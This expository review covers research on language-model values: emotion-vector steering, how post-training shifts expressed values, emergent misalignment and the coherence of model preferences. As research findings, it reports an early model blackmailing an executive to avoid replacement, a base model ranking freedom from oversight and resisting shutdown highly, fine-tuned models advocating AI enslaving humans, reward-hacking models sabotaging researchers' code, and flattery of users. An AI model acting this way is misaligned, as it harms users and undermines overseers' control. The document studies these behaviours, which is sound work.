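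The vectors also affect behavior that harms others. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that another system was about to replace it. It had the opportunity to blackmail the executive in charge, and did so in 22% of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering it towards "calm" made blackmail less common. The version Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

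Without steering, the model typically expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead, so it could describe what was wrong with an act and still perform it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered it away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often and expressed few such reservations.

An emotion's valence is also a poor guide to what is right. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The experiments with these vectors are therefore better evidence that valence influences a model's choices than evidence that moral distinctions do.

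### Before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the preference experiment on the base version of the model. Steering worked there too, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.85 in the original experiment. Most activities kept roughly the same rank after post-training, but unsafe and disobedient ones fell sharply.

| Activity | Elo, base | Elo, post-trained | "Hostile" activity, base | "Hostile" activity, post-trained |
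|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be trusted with something important | 2003 | 2465 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Put data into tables | 1323 | 1374 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| Be free from human oversight | 1619 | 620 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Resist being shut down or modified | 1599 | 1008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Help defraud elderly people | 1155 | 583 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The Elo columns are not on exactly the same scale. The base model's preferences were weaker, so its scores count each comparison only as a win or a loss.

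The base model already ranked fraud below putting data into tables. It ranked freedom from oversight above that task, but post-training reversed the order. The "hostile" vector responded about as strongly to the words about oversight before post-training as after it, so a change in that response can't explain the reversal. Post-training must have changed something else, perhaps how strongly the model connects such activities with refusing.

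Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion vectors and preferences was "largely established during pre-training". They think post-training changed which vectors are active as the model begins to answer. "Brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" became less active. The shift was similar for neutral and distressing questions (*r* = 0.90). When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was flattered before disagreeing, while the post-trained version wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

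They derived these vectors from the post-trained model and assumed that the vectors represented the same things in the base model. The steering results support that assumption. The base model's preferences are harder to interpret because a base model continues text. The experiment gave it a dialogue in which an assistant was about to pick A or B, so its answer is a prediction of what such an assistant would say. Valence therefore guided the choices predicted for an assistant character before post-training made that character the model's usual role.

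### Why the experiments don't show feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not conclude that the model feels anything. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant or people in stories, depending on whose emotion matters most for the next words. If the model writes a sad scene for a cheerful user, the "sad" vector is active during the scene and may fade when it ends. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad even while reading a joke.

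They also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else, and it did well on similar dialogues. On ordinary text, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion in them, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The failure doesn't prove that no such state exists, but a language model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier text.

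### The same structure in open models

Other researchers have found the valence dimension in models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction with nine stories for each emotion. The highest correlation between the main dimension and human ratings of valence was 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. These figures come from the best layer and the better of two sets of stories, so a comparison with Claude's 0.81 somewhat favors these models.

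In Gemma, the structure was strongest before the middle of the network and then largely disappeared from the main dimension, while in Apertus it was almost absent until halfway through. A researcher who examined only one layer could easily have missed it. Both models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from them when in training it arose.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes.

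| Model | Correlation with human valence ratings, base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Most of the structure was therefore present before post-training, even in a model with two billion weights. The correlation rose by about 0.05 at every size, but Hollowell had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.15. That is reasonable for any single rise, but three rises of similar size may reflect a real effect.

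Some of this structure comes only from the meanings of individual words. A language model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, before any layer combines the tokens. Vectors that Hollowell built from those lists alone correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings. Neither study steered the models, so the results confirm that the valence dimension is common but not that it guides choices.

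### Steering moral answers

Researchers have also steered models with moral directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found directions for five moral foundations in seven base models, then added these directions while the models and their post-trained versions answered a moral questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives each foundation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, a stronger push towards a foundation steadily raised its score, and a push the other way lowered it.

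This worked in base models, so moral representations can influence a model's stated judgements before post-training. Post-training strengthened the effect in some developers' models and weakened it in others'. The same relative push moved the answers of the post-trained Llama-3.1 8B more than three times as far as those of its base version (a slope of 1.42 versus 0.41). In Mistral-7B the slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62, while in the Qwen models it fell by a factor of two to four.

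The separation between moral and merely unconventional content also changed unevenly. It grew for care in Llama-3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, and it shrank for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers describe this as selective rewiring of structure that pretraining had built. That fits the steering results well, but a questionnaire measures explicit judgement, and someone who agrees that compassion matters may still refuse to help. The researchers also used whichever layer gave the best results, as they did in their test on Reddit posts.

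### How fine-tuning sets expressed values

Post-training usually has two stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on sample requests and answers. *Preference optimisation* then trains it on pairs of answers, making answers like the preferred one in each pair more likely. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked what models said about contested topics through both stages. The models were base versions of Llama 3 (three and eight billion weights) and Qwen3 (four and eight billion).

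1. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from prompts written by people in 75 countries.
2. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times.
3. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with it 92% of the time.
4. The average for a topic counted as the model's value on that topic.

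A rise in neutral answers from 30% to 68%, for example, is a *drift* of 0.38. The smaller Llama model moved this far on immigration when fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training. When the same base model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed (0.01) and support rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but each model moved toward the most common stance in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

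Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation then rarely changed these values much, but their figures are more mixed. The table shows how support changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, with three common methods.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

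A change of 0.27 is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration, so "rarely" fits the results for abortion better than those for climate change.

The changes were probably small because the two answers in a typical pair differ more in style than in stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts and labelled either the supportive or the opposing answers as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO, which adjusts a model directly from such pairs, produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO still changed almost nothing, because it penalises answers that depart from those of the fine-tuned model. SimPO, which stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin,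 produced a drift of 0.15. Preference optimisation can therefore change expressed values, but how far depends on the data and the method.

"Value" here means a stance expressed in an answer, which is much narrower than value recognition. The earlier chatbot often declined to take sides, and a model trained on its conversations learns to do the same. The model could learn this without losing a stance it already had. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining or examine the models' internal activity, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning added a value or only changed what the models say.

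### When conduct turns against value

Training can also make a model act against values it previously expressed. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

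Sofroniew and colleagues mention a related result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Those models then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, including the researchers' own code.

The breadth of the change suggests that the network retained its knowledge of value. The examples of flawed code contained no opinions about humanity and no advice on how to live. For training on this code to change answers on those subjects, the network must already have represented flawed code and harmful answers as alike, and the obvious likeness is that both are ways of harming people. If fine-tuning had erased the difference between good and bad, the answers should have become careless or muddled. Instead, many were harmful in ways that fitted the question, which is evidence that the network still represented the difference, just as a pupil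 who gets nearly every true-or-false question wrong probably knows the answers, since guessing would get half of them right.

The purpose of the code also mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on those examples did not make the model's other answers harmful. The code was just as insecure, but nobody was being deceived. This resembles the distinction between outcome and intention, which children apply more reliably as they grow older.

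Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. That is far too few examples to teach a network from scratch what harms people, so the model probably still had most of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity, which they called a toxic persona, and steering the model towards it made harmful answers more likely.

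To write a villain's answer to an unfamiliar question, a model has to work out what would do harm in that situation. This is a reply to the objection that the network had only learned to imitate villains, which would require knowing how they talk but not what is wrong with them. The pupil comparison has limits, because about 80% of the answers to the selected questions were not harmful. Fine-tuning made harmful answers more likely but did not consistently reverse the model's choices.

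Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe to distinguish better acts from worse ones before the harmful fine-tuning, then applying it again afterwards and asking the model to judge other people's conduct. If the probe still worked and the judgements were still sound while the model's own advice was harmful, the model would roughly resemble Dung's amoralist. If the probe worked but the judgements had reversed, the model would still represent the distinction but no longer report it honestly. There would be reason to think the knowledge was gone only if the probe failed too, and even then the network might be encoding it in a different direction.

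### Learning values late or selecting among them

Post-training could give a model values it lacked, or it could select which values the model expresses from the many it learned to represent in pretraining. If post-training adds values, steering a base model with a value direction should have little effect, and teaching or reversing a value should take a lot of training. If it mostly selects among existing values, steering should already work in the base model, and changes to the model's values should be fast and easy to undo.

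For broad distinctions such as pleasant and unpleasant, or caring and uncaring, the evidence favours the view that fine-tuning selects from what the base model already represents. Steering shifted preferences in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and questionnaire answers in base models from three other families. Llama's stance on immigration changed within the first tenth of fine-tuning, and training on a few hundred examples largely undid emergent misalignment.

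Selection is a less satisfying explanation for more specific priorities. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked freedom from human oversight fairly high, and the post-trained version ranked it near the bottom. On the selection account, pretraining had already supplied the idea of an assistant who accepts oversight, and post-training picked it out. This explains very little, because pretraining text contains almost every value anyone has written about, so the same could be said of any value a model learned.

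Researchers could test this question by fine-tuning a model to treat an arbitrary act as wrong, such as naming a river before a mountain, and counting how many examples it needs before it applies the rule in new situations. They would then do the same for a familiar value that the model rarely expresses. If the familiar value took far fewer examples, the model was probably drawing on something it had learned in pretraining. If both took about the same number, fast learning would not be evidence that fine-tuning selects values the model already knows.

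These experiments don't show when during pretraining a model's knowledge of value begins to influence its choices, because the base models had all finished pretraining. Researchers could find out by steering a model at closely spaced checkpoints. If a probe could distinguish better acts from worse ones at step 3,000 but steering changed no answers until step 20,000, the model would have represented value well before using it. Steering might fail at an early checkpoint only because the model can't yet answer questions. To check for this, researchers would also need to steer with something unrelated to value, such as tense, and see when that began to change the model's output.

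## Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

More capable language models contradict themselves less often when they choose between pairs of outcomes. But results did not improve steadily with size on a harder test from June 2026, which measures whether models consistently favour better versions of the same outcome.

Preferences are *coherent* if they fit a single ranking from worst to best. The convergence claim, that better reasoning leads a system to recognise what is valuable, requires more than coherence, because a coherent ranking can have terrible things at the top. But it is hard to credit a system with recognising which outcomes are better if its choices fit no ranking.

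### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 18 open and five proprietary models and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may answer differently each time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs where the preference looked close.

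They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome *x* a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with a mean μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean utility of 1.0, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.5. The difference is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the language model should choose the horse with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or about 0.66.

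A program finds the means and variances that best reproduce some of the choices, then uses them to predict the others. Accurate predictions mean that one ranking, plus some noise, describes the choices well. Cycles are evidence against such a ranking. If a model usually picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over $10, and $10 over the horse, no set of means can fit all three choices.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Cyclic preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

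The utilities also partly matched the models' answers to open-ended questions. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is suggestive, although the models were still only stating a preference.

Mazeika and colleagues describe coherent values as emerging with scale. They compared finished chat models of different sizes, so their results don't show when in training the coherence appears or how much of it comes from post-training.

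### Firmer preferences or better reading?

A model could become more coherent just by understanding the questions better. If a model has a fixed ranking and gives the answer matching it with probability *c*, independently each time, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes is *c*(1 − *c*). If the model misreads 40% of the questions and guesses at those, *c* is 0.8 and cycles occur 16% of the time. If it misreads only 2%, *c* is 0.99 and cycles occur about 1% of the time, even though its preferences are the same. MMLU also requires a model to read a question and answer with a letter, so the same skill could raise both its MMLU score and its coherence.

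The treatment of option order adds to this doubt. Some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model must choose. They averaged the answers across both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and the fit improved considerably. Their interpretation is reasonable for close calls in a strong model, but a weak model that can't follow the comparison might also fall back on one letter, and averaging would record its confusion as indifference.

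Coherent preferences don't guarantee that a model is responding to value. For example, if a program always chose the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence against such superficial rules in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models' rankings stayed much the same when the questions appeared in seven languages, with different labels, or after long passages of computer code.

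### Later tests of the trend

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers and measured capability with the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because many of the models scored near the top of MMLU. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. However, several models strongly favoured options in one position. Because the options were in random order, a model that always chose the first would in effect choose at random and produce many cycles. If this bias was more common in the weaker models, it could partly explain why the more capable models had fewer cycles.

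Among newer models, the simple test may no longer distinguish large models from small ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas, such as policy and animals, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. It predicted 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

Models that rarely produce cycles can still break other rules of consistent choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for an eight-billion-weight Qwen 3 model to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. All the models did worst on a different rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should not switch to coffee because the café also sells juice.

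Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, more directly challenge the idea of a single noisy ranking. They gave seven open models pairs of options and asked which person a runaway car should kill, which joke was funnier, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. In the first task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

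Chawla and colleagues' main test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 79% of the time and B over C 54% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 79% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain. They conclude that a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item can't account for the choices, and propose that each model mixes several rankings.

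This doesn't refute the Thurstonian fit, because *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. If we add a third outcome with a mean of 0 and a variance of 3.5, the formula gives 79% for the horse over the kayak and 54% for the kayak over the third outcome, but only 69% for the horse over the third outcome. So a single ranking can break the rule if some outcomes are noisier than others. A reliable cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because a single ranking can't produce one.

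A model that needs several rankings also doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for city populations, although cities have only one correct order by population. The method is less reliable with that many rankings, but ignorance or inconsistent guessing seems a more likely explanation than five points of view. Newer and larger models did not always need fewer rankings. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking and the older Gemma 3 12B needed about two, but for jokes Gemma 4 31B needed about three and Gemma 3 12B needed one.

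### Preferring a better version of the same thing

Someone who prefers an outcome to some alternative should normally also prefer an improved version of it to that alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used this idea to test whether preferences extend to new cases:

1. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps.
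2. They varied quality or severity, not number. A ladder could run from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five.
3. They kept 100 ladders after checks in which another model, GPT-5.5, had to agree on the order of the steps.
4. They had each model choose between every step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time.

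This gives seven percentages for each ladder and unrelated statement, showing how often the model chose each step. *Strict monotonicity* requires that the percentage never fall from one step to the next. The series 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48, because the model would then be choosing a better version less often than a worse one.

Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off. On average, 59.5% of the series passed according to the main results, or 58.1% according to a caption. Performance did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3% of the time, the larger Mini 54.1%, and the full GPT-5.4 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time.

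These figures make the models look more disordered than they are, because a series fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of series would pass. A statistically reliable upward trend appeared in 77.2% of the series, so the models were usually responding to the improvement. When they compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They could therefore recognise which version was better, but didn't apply this consistently when comparing each version with something else.

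The test is also too easy in one respect. A series that stays at 0% or 100% never falls, so it passes even if the improvements have no effect on the model's choices. Such a series can be reasonable, since even the worst generator is better than an asteroid strike. But a very decisive model can therefore score well without showing that it values the better versions more. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and the lowest share of series with a reliable upward trend, 58.0%.

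Ajayi and colleagues warn that *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes comparisons between models of different sizes hard to interpret. If a small model learned its preferences from a larger one, its score doesn't show what a model of that size would develop by itself. They suggest that distillation may even make preferences more coherent, which would help to explain why Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. This is still a guess, and to test it, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same text, with and without imitation of a larger model.

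Ajayi and colleagues also note that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, topics people disagree about, and most consistent about life and species. They suggest the models reproduce contradictions in human writing. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

An earlier experiment, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), also found that the models it tested responded inconsistently to changes in degree. It gave eight models six kinds of trade-off in which they could score more points by accepting a worse option. The models' choices depended reliably on how bad that option was in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

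### Does reasoning make preferences more orderly?

Switching reasoning on lets a model write out its thinking before it answers. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off bears more directly on the relation between reasoning and value than comparing models of different sizes. Six of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested had both settings.

| Model | Series without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Series with a reliable rise, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
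|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. But all the large gains were in the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size and that it uses an ordering the model already has rather than creating a new one.

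The last two columns make that conclusion less secure, because reasoning also reduced the share of series with a reliable rise in all six models. Reasoning may have made the models more decisive, so that more series stayed at 0% or 100%. Some of the apparent gain in order would then come from series in which the model did not respond to the differences between steps. Counting dips only in series where the model's choice changes somewhere along the ladder would help to separate this effect from a real gain in order.

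*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) seems to find the opposite effect, that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The paper defines "incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency rather than constant bias, and that share can rise while the model improves. For example, if bias and inconsistency each contribute 20 points of error, the share is 50%. If better reasoning cuts bias to 5 points and inconsistency to 10, the share rises to 67% even though inconsistency has halved. The paper also finds that larger reasoning budgets reduce the share, so the length of a model's reasoning may partly reflect how hard the task was for it.

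### Consistent preferences can be bad ones

Consistent preferences can still be bad ones. The imagined paperclip maximiser would pass all these tests of consistency if it always preferred more paperclips to fewer. In a less extreme example from real models, Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. A model can hold that preference consistently, but it would make the model a worse adviser.

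Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for one in another. They report a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. To get such rates, they fitted a curve for each country in which the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*.

This calculation can turn a modest preference into a large ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.3 for both countries and *b* is 0.69 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because 0.3 × ln 10 is about 0.69. But if the variances are 0.5 each, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 75% of the time. The ratio is large mainly because the model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives.

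A model's preferences may also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on a scale. The model valued the lives equally when the scale included a neutral midpoint, but ranked them by country when it didn't. The forced choice may have revealed a slight bias that the model wouldn't otherwise show, or it may have created a preference that the model didn't have before. Either way, a model whose forced choices fit a ranking well might not follow that ranking when it could decline to choose.

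A coherent ranking isn't necessarily correct, and its correctness is hardest to judge where people disagree. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 teaching scenarios and found almost no cycles in its preferences (99.78% transitivity). The model largely agreed with a panel of 23 experts where they agreed among themselves, and differed mainly where they were divided, for example over whether an AI tutor should give emotional support. We can't tell from its consistency on that question whether it recognised something that half the panel had missed or just settled on one side.
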